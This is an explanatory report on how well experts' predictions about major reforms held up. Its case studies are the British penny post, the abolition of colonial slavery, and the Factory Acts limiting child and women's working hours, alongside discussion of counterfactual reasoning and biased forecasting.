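# How well experts predicted the effects of major social reforms and new institutions

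## How a prediction about a reform can be checked

Before a parliament passes a large social reform, economists, officials, doctors, manufacturers and campaigners usually predict its effects. Such reforms include freeing slaves, shortening the factory day, widening the vote, banning alcohol, founding a health service, limiting smoke and giving up a national currency. Historians and economists can later compare the predictions with what happened. This can help legislators decide how far to trust the same sorts of people on new questions, including how artificial intelligence will affect society. The comparison is difficult, mostly because nobody can observe what would have happened without the reform.

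The British penny post illustrates most of the difficulties in checking a prediction about a reform. In the 1830s the Post Office charged for letters by distance and by the sheet, and a letter from Dublin to London typically cost 1s 3d. In January 1837 Rowland Hill, an educator from outside the department, proposed that a letter should go anywhere in the country for a penny, paid in advance. That November the Earl of Lichfield, who ran the service as Postmaster General, told the House of Lords that the plan was impracticable. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, he calculated that the number of letters paying postage would have to rise from 42 or 43 million to 480 million to bring in the same revenue, and said it was "madness to suppose" that it could. Less than three weeks later Lord Brougham, a former Lord Chancellor, disagreed. In a speech also in Hansard, he said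 that the revenue might dip but would eventually recover and greatly exceed its old level, partly because of extra letters and partly because cheap post would increase trade, which would increase every branch of the revenue.

The uniform penny post began in January 1840. According to the Postal Museum's *Rowland Hill’s postal reforms*, chargeable letters rose from about 76 million in 1839 to almost 350 million by 1850. Lichfield was therefore wrong that the reform could not be done, though he was right for the first decade that letters would not reach 480 million. His estimate of existing traffic was poor. He had told the Lords in June, in an earlier debate in Hansard, that it was 170 million letters, while Hill had put it at about 80 million, much nearer the museum's count. The verdict on revenue depends on the measure used. The museum says that revenue fell and then "soon recovered", which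 is truer of gross receipts than of the surplus after expenses, which the two peers were arguing about. Brougham's larger prediction, that cheap letters would enrich the whole country, is the hardest to check because so much else was changing British trade in the same years.

Both sides in that quarrel said the experts were with them. Brougham held that no authority on postage stood higher than the merchants who paid it. He mocked a Commons committee for deferring to Post Office officers as "the best judges" when they unanimously declared an earlier scheme, for faster mail coaches, "totally impracticable". Hill went further, arguing in a passage quoted in the BBC's *The Penny Post revolutionary who transformed how we send letters* that long familiarity with a department makes people insensible to its defects. No definition of "expert" will settle that argument, so a broad one is best. It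 should cover anyone whose training, office or long experience bore on the reform and whose opinion legislators or the public took into account. That includes economists, doctors, the officials who would have to run the scheme, manufacturers, and campaigners who had studied the matter. The definition cannot require experts to be disinterested, since that would exclude nearly everyone who knew the costs. It also cannot require them to have been right, since their accuracy is the subject of this report.

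### Four kinds of claim

Lichfield and Brougham were each making several predictions at once, and a fair score keeps them apart.

Some predictions were about feasibility, whether anyone could carry out the reform. Events usually settle such claims quickly, provided that the scheme in operation is the one the forecaster had in mind. Others were about cost, which includes both what the state spends and what those bound by a rule spend to obey it (compliance cost). Lichfield pointed out that his sorting clerks already strained to handle 30,000 letters between five and half past seven in the evening, and that ten times as many letters would need many more clerks and a bigger building. Hill had allowed about £225,000 for the extra expense, which Lichfield thought far too little. Accounts can settle such a dispute if they were kept in the right form.

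A reform also has a direct aim, which in this case was to let people write to each other cheaply and therefore more often. It can also have wider effects on society. In its petition for Hill's plan, the City of London promised benefits to commerce, manufactures and agriculture, to the education of the people and to "friendly intercourse". Such effects take decades to appear and have many causes besides the reform.

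Each claim in a prediction needs to be checked separately, because knowledge of one subject does not carry over to another. A Postmaster General knows about sorting, so his estimate of how many clerks he needs deserves weight, but he has little basis for predicting how many letters people would write at a twelfth of the price. Forecasters easily move from a claim they are equipped to make, such as that a reform will be expensive for their own organization, to one they are not, such as that it will ruin the country. A critic who shows that the second claim was wrong may wrongly dismiss the first as well.

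### Conditional forecasts and the counterfactual

Nearly all these claims are conditional forecasts, predictions of what will happen if a legislature adopts a given reform. If it adopts something else, the forecast is not tested. Brougham raised this problem after the government offered a limited trial of stamped covers. He complained that the trial might fail repeatedly without providing any evidence about Hill's plan, yet look enough like the plan for the public to think it had failed. Viscount Duncannon, speaking for the government, and Lichfield both conceded that it could not count as a trial of Hill's scheme.

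Predictions by a reform's opponents need the same care. The *Clean Air Act of 1970* page of the Cry Wolf Project, an American campaign website that collects industry warnings, quotes a General Motors vice president's statement to Congress. He said a "complete stoppage of the entire production" was conceivable if the company had to fit catalytic converters, devices that clean exhaust gas, to all its 1975 models. A later deadline, or a rule covering only some of the cars, would have left that prediction untested. "Conceivable" also commits the speaker to very little. A forecast that gives no probability, quantity or date can look bad in hindsight without being strictly false.

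If a reform goes through as described, its effect is the difference between what happened and the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without it. In an invented example, a country's factory injuries fell by 40 a year for five years, from 1,000 a year to 800. Parliament then passed a safety law, and five years later there were 550 injuries a year. A reformer had predicted that the law would prevent 250 injuries a year, and an opponent had predicted that it would make no difference. If injuries had kept falling at the old pace without the law, they would have reached 600, so by this estimate the law prevented 50 a year. The reformer's prediction was therefore off by 200 and the opponent's by 50. Simply comparing injuries before and after the law would make the reformer appear exactly right, because it attributes the whole fall of 250 to the law.

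The reformer could still have been closer, given the same observed numbers. Perhaps the earlier improvement had come from easy changes that were nearly used up, and injuries would have levelled off at 700 without the law. In that case the law prevented 150 injuries, which is closer to the reformer's prediction than to the opponent's. Economists call an estimate made before a reform takes effect ex ante, and an estimate of the same quantity made afterwards ex post. An ex post estimate also depends on someone's judgement about what would have happened without the reform.

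Brougham was careful about conditions, but he did not separate the effect of a reform from other changes. He mocked the Post Office's old fears about fast mail coaches by pointing out that its revenue had since grown from £150,000 to £1,500,000 a year. But more than fifty years had passed, and some of the tenfold rise came from taxation. The Postal Museum notes that postage was high after the Napoleonic Wars because the state was using it as a tax. The growth in letters after 1840 can't all be credited to the penny post either, since the museum says the reform coincided with a rise in literacy.

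### Arguments that turn up against every reform, and for it

The economist Albert Hirschman noticed that people made similar arguments against reforms two centuries apart. In *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991) he sorted these arguments into three types: perversity, futility and jeopardy. He later revisited them in an essay for The American Prospect, mainly to warn his fellow reformers, because he had found while writing the book that they had corresponding bad habits.

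| Argument against a reform | What the opponent claims | The reformer's counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Perversity | The reform will backfire and produce the opposite of what its authors intend | Disaster is so close that we must act now, whatever the consequences |
| Futility | The reform will change nothing, because it fights the natural order of things | History is moving this way, so resistance is useless |
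| Jeopardy | The reform will endanger some earlier, hard-won gain | The reform can only strengthen earlier gains, since all good things go together |

Brougham's speech includes a good example of a prediction that a reform would backfire. Post Office officials had once argued against putting guards on mail coaches. They said a guard would resist robbers and the resistance would lead to bloodshed, making the journey more dangerous.

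A forecast that fits one of Hirschman's labels can still be right, because some reforms do backfire. The New York Review of Books credits him with showing that the three objections are "often wrong", which leaves open that they are sometimes right. A scholarly reply, *Reactionary rhetoric reconsidered*, argues that he described conservatism in general and missed what is distinctive about reaction, but that distinction hardly matters for checking forecasts.

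Hirschman gives an example of a search for perverse effects. When American reformers proposed taking child support directly from absent fathers' wages, somebody circulated a memorandum listing what might go wrong. Unmarried men might press for abortions, take jobs off the books, or move to another state under a new identity. Hirschman replied that people can imagine a perverse reaction without knowing much about how often it will occur, and that even a real one may leave part of the benefit intact. A plausible mechanism becomes a forecast only when somebody estimates how many fathers will disappear. Reformers who deny that we must choose between growth and clean air need to be just as specific, and Hirschman thought reformers should look for such conflicts themselves before their opponents did.

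### Why forecasts fail

Hirschman was interested in how people argue, while Stanley Engerman's *On the Accuracy of Some Past and Present Forecasts* (2005) lists five reasons forecasts turn out wrong.

The forecaster may have the wrong model, or an incomplete one that gets the main effect right but misses side effects large enough to change the verdict. Shocks may occur that the forecaster did not allow for. The forecaster may also reason soundly from bad data, as Lichfield did. Engerman gives another example of bad data. In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons warned that limited coal would check Britain's progress within a century. Fifty years later his son used much the same analysis but moved the date out to nearly 200 years, because miners had kept finding more coal.

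Engerman's fourth cause is advocacy. People predict what helps their case, sometimes sincerely and sometimes as debating rhetoric. His main example is the campaign against slavery. Almost every reform, he writes, has supporters who believe both that it is right and that it will make the country richer. He found few exceptions. One was in early twentieth-century Australia, where members of parliament who wanted to replace indentured Pacific Islanders with European workers in the sugar industry acknowledged that this would cost about half of one per cent of national income, and said that white Australians would think it worth the price. Their motive was ugly, but a forecast that goes against its author's interest deserves more weight than one that serves it.

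Engerman gives more space to the neglect of time than to any other cause of mistaken predictions. Forecasters compare the present with a settled future state without asking how long the change will take. Thomas Jefferson called the Erie Canal "little short of madness" and a century ahead of its time, and he still thought so in 1822, when the canal was nearly finished. Malthus expected food shortages to slow British population growth within three or four decades. After the 1821 census, he postponed the slowdown by a century without changing his theory. A prediction without a date cannot be shown to be wrong, because the event could still happen. Engerman also notes that long horizons give governments time to adopt policies that change the outcome.

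### Three traps in keeping score

A warning about a reform may be a bargaining position. In 1970 Lee Iacocca of Ford said that the American clean air bill "could prevent continued production of automobiles" and was a threat to the whole economy. In *Do Corporations Cry Wolf?*, the law professor James Coleman (2015) compared this with Ford's annual report for the same year. In that report, which Iacocca also signed, Ford told investors that it had "no doubt that our industry will continue to grow".

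*How Cheap Is Corporate Talk?* (Coleman, 2017) tested whether this was typical. It compared 36 public companies' comments on American rules requiring renewable fuel in petrol and diesel, made between 2010 and 2013, with their annual filings to investors. Oil companies, which stood to lose from the rules, stressed economic danger to the regulator but told shareholders that regulation was a cost of doing business. Ethanol companies, which stood to gain, were cautiously optimistic with both audiences. This is good evidence that firms fit the message to the audience, but weaker evidence about which message was true, because companies have reasons to reassure investors and a count of negative and positive statements cannot show that any particular one was false.

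Coleman also says that "there are wolves", meaning that some complaints are justified. The fuel law required 500 million gallons of cellulosic biofuel (made from woody or fibrous plant matter) in 2012, and producers made none. An official who had dismissed every complaint about that law as bluff would have been badly wrong on this point. Supporters also use predictions to bargain. Engerman remarks that the first cost projections for public works were often deliberately low, to make the projects politically acceptable. It is fair to both sides to score each prediction as it was stated and to record what the speaker stood to gain.

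A second difficulty is that people can act on a warning and so prevent the harm it predicts. Mica (2015), in *The “Merton Classification” in Sociology of the Unintended and Unexpected*, recounts that the sociologist Robert Merton listed public predictions among the sources of unexpected outcomes in a 1936 article. One oil company in Coleman's study told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that the fuel rules would cause "severe economic harm" if they stayed unchanged. For 2014, the agency proposed lowering the total requirement to 15.21 billion gallons, although the statute called for raising it to 18.15 billion. If a regulator relaxes a rule and the harm never comes, the outcome doesn't show whether the warning was right. The agency also had other reasons to lower the requirement, since fuel sales had fallen and the cellulosic fuel did not exist.

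Anyone whose warning did not come true can claim that a change in policy averted the danger. Engerman quotes a business school dean's joke that a good forecaster must be able to predict the future confidently and explain away the past with equal confidence. The excuse should count only where the record shows that somebody changed the policy and that the change dealt with the predicted danger.

Finally, collections of famous mistakes can mislead, because their editors choose entries for being wrong. The Cry Wolf Project's *Quotes* page describes its archive as a chronicle of "the false predictions and hyperbole" of people who opposed laws and protections. The archive includes Iacocca's sentence, which the project took from a *New Republic* list of right-wing visions of apocalypse, so two sets of editors had selected it as a mistake. Some entries are not predictions. The project's *Academics*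 page includes a finance specialist's statement that there was no evidence of significant discrimination in mortgage lending, which is a claim about the present.

The quotations can still be accurate, and the archive is a useful guide to who said what about which law, but it cannot show how often industry warnings fail. The Cry Wolf Project nevertheless republishes commentary claiming that opponents' forecasts of job losses "never came true". If industries issued a thousand warnings, an archive of the absurd ones would look the same whether a hundred were absurd or all of them were. An opponent of regulation could compile reformers' broken promises in the same way, and that would prove as little. Calculating a failure rate requires all the warnings and promises made about some class of reforms, including the dull ones that came roughly true and that nobody has quoted since. Statistical reviews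 of forecasts try to assemble such a record.

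## The abolition of slavery in the British colonies

Parliament ended slavery in Britain's Caribbean colonies in two steps. In 1807 it banned the British slave trade, which carried captive Africans to the sugar islands, and in 1833 it passed an Act freeing the people already enslaved there. Abolitionists predicted that free workers would produce sugar more cheaply than slaves, while planters predicted ruin and massacre. The planters' prediction about sugar was closer to what happened, at least in colonies with land to spare, but they were wrong to predict a massacre.

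The moral case for abolition did not depend on what happened to sugar exports. Lord Grenville, the prime minister, told the House of Lords in February 1807 that his bill against the slave trade "rests upon justice". He said Parliament could have weighed how far to go only if nothing but humanity or the interests of the empire had been at stake. William Wilberforce, who led the campaign in the Commons, wrote in *A Letter on the Abolition of the Slave Trade* (1807) that expediency was a "vague, fluctuating, and often vicious instructress" compared with justice. In the mid-1820s a campaigner argued in *The colony of Sierra Leone vindicated* that Parliament, by condemning the trade as unjust, had already admitted its victims' moral right to freedom. But campaigners also needed forecasts to persuade members of Parliament who feared for the colonies.

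### The promise of free labour

In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Adam Smith made the best-known argument that free labour was cheaper in the end than slave labour, even though the employer had to pay wages. He reasoned that a slave does as little as he can get away with because he gains nothing by working harder, while a free worker can earn more by doing more.

Engerman points out that every slave owner knew about this problem and tried to solve it, and that the ancient Greeks had devised rewards to get more work out of slaves. Smith also accepted that an owner's behaviour affected how well his slaves worked. He therefore identified a disadvantage of slavery but did not show that it outweighed what the owner gained by compulsion.

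Campaigners turned Smith's point about effort into a promise that ending slavery would raise output and lower prices. Engerman says this was the better forecast for attracting support. In 1805 an MP named Huddlestone asked the Commons why sugar from the East Indies cost less than sugar from the West Indies, despite the much longer voyage, and answered that free men made it. *Review of the Quarterly Review*, a campaign pamphlet, accused a leading journal of defying the accepted principles of political economy by suggesting that slaves produced more than free workers. But the promise also assumed that freed people would keep working on the sugar estates at wages the planters could afford, which does not follow from Smith's point.

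The historian Seymour Drescher doubts that many informed people believed the promise. His book *The Mighty Experiment* (2002) traces how economics and population statistics entered the politics of slavery, and Marques (2003) sets out its evidence in a review, *Seymour Drescher, The Mighty Experiment*. Smith never said outright that planters would make more money by freeing their slaves. David Ricardo, Thomas Malthus and other leading economists after him said almost nothing on the question, or said things that did not help the abolitionists. James Stephen, a prominent abolitionist, knew that free labour could not compete with slave labour on the plantations as they were. In the 1820s the movement's leaders even opposed allies who wanted to hurry emancipation, arguing that slaves first needed training in habits of work.

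Marques thinks Drescher reads too much into the silence of Smith's successors. In 1788, when an MP reprinted a pamphlet defending slavery on economic grounds, some farming journals declined to answer it because a rebuttal would insult their readers' intelligence. Smith's successors may have kept quiet for the same reason. Levy (2001) also places economists much nearer the centre of the movement, and argues in *How the Dismal Science Got its Name* that political economy got its gloomy nickname because it helped bring about emancipation. The economists' silence is weak evidence either way. Better evidence for Drescher's view is that the movement's leaders wanted to delay a change that they said would pay for itself.

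### Two centuries to fill Jamaica

The abolitionist Wilberforce calculated how long the slave trade would have to continue if planters kept importing people until they had cultivated all of Jamaica. Engerman cites the passage containing this calculation for a different claim, that Wilberforce and William Pitt, prime minister for most of the campaign against the trade, estimated that slavery would take between 220 and 250 years to die out once the trade had stopped.

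He credited the arithmetic to "a high authority". Jamaica had 256,000 slaves, and most of its land was uncultivated. Working the rest would take another 600,000 people at one time. If population and cultivation kept growing at their past rate, the island would need at least 220 years to reach that total, which implies growth of only about half of one per cent a year. Because so many captives died, the planters would have to take far more than a million people from Africa to reach it. Grenville gave the Lords a similar figure of two or three centuries and said Trinidad would take even longer.

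Wilberforce was arguing against politicians who wanted to abolish the slave trade gradually, once the planters were ready. The planters had said they meant to settle all the empty land, so they would not be ready in the lifetime of anyone then alive. Parliament banned the trade in 1807, so nobody can test a forecast of what would have happened by 2027 without the ban.

Later forecasts about the United States did use the reasoning Engerman had in mind. Where land is plentiful, free people can farm for themselves, so an employer who wants a large workforce has to pay high wages or use force. As the population grows and land runs short, more people compete for work and wages fall, until hiring a worker costs no more than owning one. In 1843 George Tucker, a Virginia economist, took the population density at which serfdom had died out in England, adjusted it for soil and living standards, and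 calculated that American slavery would last a little over eighty more years. His date was far too late, since war ended slavery after twenty-two years, but the link he drew between plentiful land and forced labour explains much of what happened in the Caribbean.

One of the abolitionists' population forecasts was tested and proved wrong. Planters said they needed new captives merely to replace the slaves who died. Grenville replied with figures that he and Pitt had worked out for Jamaica, in which deaths exceeded births by 3½ per cent between 1698 and 1730, by 1¾ per cent between 1755 and 1769, and by only a twenty-fourth of one per cent around 1800. Those figures included newly landed Africans, who died in especially large numbers, so Grenville concluded that the settled population could already maintain itself. But according to Marques, the first statistics of the 1820s showed slave populations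 falling in nearly all the British islands, while that of the United States was growing. The campaigners then used the failure of their own forecast as evidence that planters were starving their slaves and working them to death.

### Ruin and massacre

Planters and other opponents of abolition warned that ending the slave trade would hold back growth and endanger white colonists. In 1789 Edwards, a Jamaican planter and historian, told the island's legislators that without the trade every uncultivated acre would remain an "unexplored, unimproved, unproductive wilderness". In 1804 Lord Temple told the Commons that a ban would mean death for every white person in the islands. Opponents pointed to St Domingo, the French colony that became Haiti, where slaves had risen and overthrown their masters.

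Grenville argued that both dangers came from continuing the slave trade. He said that the planters already had more sugar than they could sell, and that importing more slaves would certainly ruin them. He blamed the violence in St Domingo on broken promises to the slaves, and thought that abolishing the trade was the only way to avoid similar violence in British islands. Wilberforce likewise said that abolition would be "ultimately and permanently beneficial" to the planters.

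Wilberforce also wrote that people had often predicted disaster from reforms and had usually exaggerated. Shipowners and merchants, for example, had fought a law regulating conditions on slave ships, then admitted within a few years that it had done them good. His other example came from an opponent of abolition, who had told the Commons in 1792 about bound labourers in Scottish coal mines. Mine owners had insisted that if the labourers were freed, no free person would do the work and the price of coal would soar, but within a year of their release the fear had "vanished into smoke".

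Two chosen examples cannot show how often such fears come true, and the mining case was a poor guide to emancipation in the Caribbean, because a freed Scottish miner still had to work for wages, while a freed field worker in Jamaica might find hillside land to plant. Better comparisons were available by the 1820s. Haiti had been the largest sugar exporter of the eighteenth century. Its population grew after its revolution, but within two or three decades it had almost stopped exporting sugar. Sierra Leone, founded in 1787 as a settlement for free black people, had failed commercially.

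Abolitionists explained both cases away. Haiti had developed outside European control, and Edward Stanley, one of the chief promoters of emancipation, said it had "proved nothing at all". They blamed Sierra Leone's troubles on nearby slave traders and the wars with France. Wilberforce had even cited Sierra Leone as decisive proof that Africans would work for hire as willingly as anyone else. He may have been right, but people willing to work for hire might still not cut cane for a planter if they had better options.

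### What happened after 1833

A slave revolt in Jamaica in 1831, followed by about 5,000 petitions with millions of signatures, finally led Parliament to abolish slavery. By Marques's account, the Act freed about 780,000 people and paid their owners £20 million, or roughly £26 for each person freed. The freed people received none of it. The Act also required them to keep working until 1840, in a system called apprenticeship. Drescher says this clause "showed the limits of parliamentary faith in free labor".

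The predicted massacre did not happen. Marques reports no violence during apprenticeship and says that living standards rose. Sugar output fell slightly, but a higher London price cushioned the planters. Apprentices seemed to work productively for pay in their free hours, as Smith would have expected. The more radical abolitionists, encouraged by these results and angry that apprentices were still forced to work, campaigned against apprenticeship, and it ended two years early, in 1838.

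The good results of those four years were poor evidence about what would come next, because apprenticeship still tied workers to the estates by law. The government's limited trial of stamped covers before the penny post had likewise tested a different scheme from the one that followed. After 1838 former slaves could leave, and in the colonies with few people and much empty land, many left to set up small farms and grow their own food. Colonial governments passed vagrancy laws to keep them on the estates, but enforced the laws weakly and could not make anyone sign a labour contract. Wages rose, land lost value, and the output of sugar and other tropical crops fell.

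The results differed between colonies. In Jamaica, which was large and had much empty land, sugar output fell sharply. Barbados and Antigua were small, and estates already occupied most of the usable land. Former slaves there had few places to go and mostly kept working for planters, and sugar production did not collapse. This pattern fits the land explanation, although a comparison of three islands is not a controlled experiment.

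### How land upset Smith's argument

An invented example shows how Smith could be right that free workers try harder and still be wrong about the result of emancipation. Suppose a slave produces sugar worth 10 pence a day and costs 6 pence to keep, leaving the planter 4 pence. A free worker has a reason to try harder and produces 12 pence worth. On an island without spare land, he needs a job and accepts 7 pence, leaving the planter 5 pence. Emancipation has then raised both output and profit, as the campaigners promised. On an island with spare land, he can grow food worth 14 pence a day for his family. The planter would have to pay him at least that much, and so would lose at least 2 pence a day. The estate therefore shrinks or closes, although free labour is more productive than slave labour on both islands.

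Engerman points out that Smith's case against slavery left out hunger. Smith's friend David Hume had written that necessity "is the great spur to industry and invention", and other writers of the time observed that hunger could compel people as effectively as a whip. A landless worker has to accept what employers offer, so his low wage reflects his lack of alternatives as well as his greater effort.

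The abolitionists had the relevant facts. Wilberforce's figures imply that well over half of Jamaica's cultivable land lay idle in 1807. He used them to show how long the slave trade might last, but he seems not to have noticed that they also showed how easily freed people might do without the planters. The wilderness that Edwards had expected to stay empty gave former slaves a way to leave the estates.

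Land was one cause of the planters' troubles, and the loss of tariff protection was another. British tariffs had protected West Indian sugar from foreign competitors. Levy and Peart's *The Secret History of the Dismal Science. Part II* describes those tariffs as part of the bargain for emancipation and quotes Lord Denman, a former Lord Chief Justice, who in 1853 thought the promise of higher duties on slave-grown sugar had been worth more to the owners than the £20 million. Parliament began to withdraw the protection in 1846. Planters then had to compete with Cuba and Brazil, which were still importing slaves, and dozens of British trading houses failed. The tariff change cannot explain the fall in output between 1838 and 1846, but it makes the later losses a poor measure of the effect of emancipation alone. It also matters for judging the promise of cheap sugar, because the more open market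 gave British buyers access to sugar that slaves had grown.

Historians also dispute what would have happened without emancipation. In the 1940s Eric Williams argued that the British islands had been in decline since the late eighteenth century because of worn-out soil, hurricanes, overproduction and stronger rivals. If so, emancipation only hastened a coming collapse. Drescher answered him in the 1970s using the same trade statistics. Williams had left out some of the data, and the full series showed imports and exports growing well past their levels before the American Revolution. Decline began only after 1820, and Drescher attributes it to the ban on the slave trade. If he is right, as Marques accepts, Wilberforce was wrong to tell the planters that the ban would benefit them.

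### Judging the experiment

In 1853 "Jamaica distress", an article in the Westminster Review, called emancipation England's "great philanthropic experiment". By then many people in Britain thought the experiment had failed. The essayist Thomas Carlyle went furthest, proposing in December 1849 to force black people back into slavery. He blamed the islands' troubles on their supposed idleness, and claimed they grew pumpkins for themselves when they should have been growing sugar and spices for Europe.

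John Stuart Mill replied a month later. He asked why growing pepper should be nobler than growing food, and denied that work had any value apart from its purpose. Levy and Peart read this as an economist's point that former slaves could judge for themselves whether an hour of leisure was worth more than the wages they gave up. By this reasoning, a family that leaves an estate to farm its own plot may be much better off, even though the colony's exports fall. The sugar figures are a fair test of the campaigners' promise, which was about sugar, but they are weak evidence of whether emancipation improved the lives of the people it freed.

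Marques concludes from Drescher's evidence that the opponents of abolition generally forecast better than the abolitionists, except on the moral question. This is fair for sugar and the supply of labour, but it gives the opponents too much credit on violence. The abolitionists also predicted the effect on other countries better. Some people had feared that an economic failure in the British islands would encourage slave owners elsewhere and prolong slavery indefinitely. Supporters of the 1833 Act said instead that "the world will be shamed into imitation", and Marques judges that they were entirely right. Other Western governments did abolish slavery, though none copied the British method in full. Britain did not repeat it either. In India it freed slaves slowly and without compensating their owners, and later in the century it joined other European powers in using forced labour in Africa.

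## Child labour laws and the ten-hour day

In 1833, Parliament limited the hours that children could work in British textile mills. Further Factory Acts followed in 1844 and 1847, and the 1847 Act set a ten-hour day for women and teenagers. An eminent economist, most mill owners and even a factory inspector had predicted that a ten-hour day would ruin the cotton industry, but it did not. Reformers also hoped that laws could end child labour, and the evidence for this is more mixed. It is stronger in the United States than in Britain, and in India a ban seems to have increased child labour.

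### Whose hours the Acts limited

The 1833 Act barred children under nine from textile factories and limited those under thirteen to eight hours of work a day, with two hours of school. Nobody under eighteen could work more than twelve hours on a weekday or nine on a Saturday. Silk mills, which relied on children more than any other textile mills, were exempt from most of the rules on child workers. The 1844 Act lowered the starting age to eight but cut the working day for children under thirteen, known as half-timers, to six and a half hours, with three hours of school. It also gave women the same twelve-hour limit as teenagers. The 1847 Act reduced the limit for both groups to ten hours.

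None of this applied to men. The MP Henry Edwards, whom Throndson quotes in *A Question of Principle or Degree*, said that limiting men's hours would deprive "the frugal and industrious artisan" of a chance to earn more for his family. But men could not easily run a cotton mill alone. In 1837 the economist Nassau Senior wrote in *Letters on the Factory Act* that almost no mill worked without people under eighteen. He accused the mule spinners, the skilled men who ran the largest spinning machines, of spreading stories of cruelty to children. He said they knew that Parliament would not legislate for adults and hoped that a ten-hour limit for everyone under eighteen would shorten their own day too. Senior thought the stories were unfounded, but he agreed that such a limit would shorten the men's day.

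Limiting only the youngest children's hours did not have that effect. Most of the mills Senior visited employed one set of children for the first eight hours and ran without them for the last four. The spinners, who hired the children as assistants, ended up with more work and less pay.

The 1833 Act was meant to work by relays, with a second set of children replacing the first. Owners told Senior that the record-keeping made this unworkable, and he reported that relays had failed around Manchester. Leonard Horner, the government inspector for the district, replied that 524 of his 1,289 factories were using them. Horner was in a much better position to know, since Senior had seen only a few mills and had mostly talked to their owners. The fear that mills would dismiss all their children under thirteen also proved mistaken, as Senior found only four that had done so.

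### Profit in the last hour

Senior wrote his first letter to the President of the Board of Trade from Manchester on 28 March 1837. He wrote because Lord Ashley, the Tory who led the factory campaign in the Commons, was about to introduce a motion. Manufacturers had told Senior that a typical mill had £4 in buildings and machinery (fixed capital) for every £1 in raw materials and wages (circulating capital), and made a net profit of about 10 per cent a year.

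Senior therefore imagined a mill with £80,000 of fixed capital and £20,000 of circulating capital. To make a gross profit of 15 per cent, it had to produce goods worth £115,000 a year. The legal week of 69 hours averaged eleven and a half hours a day, or 23 half-hours, so each daily half-hour accounted for £5,000 of the year's output. In his calculation, the first twenty half-hours, worth £100,000, "simply replace the capital", the next one makes up for the deterioration of the mill and machinery, and the last two produce the entire net profit of £10,000.

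Nassau Senior concluded that, if prices stayed the same, cutting the working day by one hour would wipe out net profit, and cutting it by an hour and a half would leave nothing to pay for replacing worn-out machines. He had no doubt that a ten-hour law would be "utterly ruinous". The Spectator reported his conclusion that June.

Horner distrusted the profit figures. He told Senior that businessmen always tried to show "for how little they work", and that 10 per cent couldn't be the usual profit because too many people had grown rich in cotton on borrowed money. Yet he agreed that a ten-hour day would have "the most fatal consequences", and that workers would feel them first. Self-interest can't explain his agreement, because his job was to enforce the law against mill owners. But he had found Senior's reasoning about idle machinery persuasive, so his agreement was not much of an independent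 check.

### Redoing the sum

The economist Bradford DeLong points out in *Senior's 'last hour'* that Senior forgot that a mill working shorter hours needs less working capital, because it buys less cotton and coal.

By Senior's own figures, the mill turned over its £20,000 of circulating capital in "rather more than two months", or about five times a year. The £100,000 that the first twenty half-hours replace is therefore roughly the mill's annual spending on materials and wages. Senior's calculation reduced the mill's sales by an hour's output but did not reduce this spending.

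The effect on wages is less clear. Senior wrote that nearly all factory workers were paid by the piece. If so, their pay would fall with output, but they might have won higher piece rates and kept their old daily earnings. The table covers both cases and assumes, for illustration, that £60,000 of the £100,000 went to materials and £40,000 to wages.

| Yearly result | 11½ hours | 10½ hours | 10 hours |
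|---|---|---|---|
| Goods produced | £115,000 | £105,000 | £100,000 |
| Net profit as Senior calculated it | £10,000 | £0 | £5,000 loss |
| Net profit if materials fall but daily wages do not | £10,000 | £5,200 | £2,800 |
| Net profit if materials and wages both fall | £10,000 | £8,700 | £8,000 |

The mill makes a profit in every corrected case, so the figures do not support the forecast of ruin. But if workers kept their full day's pay, a ten-hour day would cost the owner more than 70 per cent of his profit, and he would have good reason to complain. If wages fell with output, the workers would bear most of the loss.

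Senior came close to seeing this when he considered a longer day. He said that a mill working thirteen hours would need about £2,600 more circulating capital, an increase on £20,000 in proportion to the three extra half-hours. But the mill would spend that £2,600 about five times a year, which he seems to have overlooked when he concluded that net profit would more than double. With the extra materials and wages counted in full, profit would rise by only about a fifth.

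Senior had a second argument, which the correction does not affect. A group of leading spinners estimated that a ten-hour day would raise prices by 16 per cent. Foreign mills usually worked thirteen hours or more, and Senior expected them to capture the export trade, which took three-quarters of British output. British mills would then produce less, each yard would cost more to make, and prices would rise again, until English cotton manufacture became "mere matter of history". This could have happened if foreign customers had cut their orders enough when prices rose, but Senior's only evidence on that point was what he had read and heard about foreign competition.

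### What happened after 1847

Opponents were still making these arguments ten years later. In March 1847, according to Hansard, an MP named Escott told the Commons that the ten-hours bill would destroy "the whole profits" of many mills and leave their workers to be supported as paupers. His example was a flax business with 2,000 people in its factory and another 4,000 outside who depended on its output. Henry Labouchere, another opponent, thought British firms would be unable to compete with foreign ones that had no limits on hours. Lord John Russell, the prime minister, answered that British industry already had disadvantages that were supposed to be crushing, and had done well despite them.

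Escott also predicted that the bill would settle nothing, because workers who got ten hours would soon ask for eight and then six. This prediction was more accurate. Throndson recounts that by 1850 some organizations were asking for a 58-hour week. *In Defence of Laissez-Faire*, a pamphlet against an earlier ten-hours measure, had "confidently predicted" the reverse, a steady approach to complete freedom in commerce and manufactures.

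The new law was easy to evade at first. It limited how long women and teenagers could work but not when, so an owner could split their ten hours across the day. Edwards told the Commons in 1850 that this left them at their employers' disposal for fifteen hours, from 5:30 a.m. to 8:30 p.m. An inspector who found a girl at her machine in the evening could hardly prove that she had already worked ten hours, and there were only four inspectors for the whole country. Ashley thought that only a small minority of owners split hours this way.

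The 1850 Act required women and teenagers to work between fixed hours, normally six in the morning and six in the evening, and to stop at two on Saturdays. In exchange, the owners got a slightly longer working day of ten and a half hours, excluding meal breaks. The Act left out children under thirteen, so a mill could still use them to assist the men before the women arrived and after they left. Parliament closed that gap in 1853. From then on, a mill that wanted to run into the evening could use only men, which finally allowed a fair test in cotton of the old prediction that limiting the hours of the young would limit everyone's.

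The cotton industry did not go bankrupt, as DeLong notes, and it kept its foreign customers. By 1860 MPs were treating the matter as settled. When one of them, Crook, proposed extending the Factory Acts to bleaching and dyeing works, he called the Acts an "unmixed benefit" to every class connected with them, according to Hansard. Another supporter of his bill said in May that "everybody knew how those predictions had been falsified". An opponent had argued in March that bleaching works were different from factories, because a factory owner could buy his material in advance and plan his work, while a bleacher had to wait for orders.

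These speeches are good evidence that the industry survived, but they include no figures for profits or wages, so we can learn little from them about what the law cost it. One early report on wages comes from the Fielden family's mills, which in 1847 cut the day to eleven hours and kept paying their day workers for twelve. That proves little about other firms, because a Fielden had introduced the ten-hours bill.

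The timing of the Act also makes it look better than it may have been, because it passed in a slump and almost any comparison with the better years that followed would favour it. Escott complained that food cost more than at any time in about twenty years, and that manufacturers had already been cutting hours for months.

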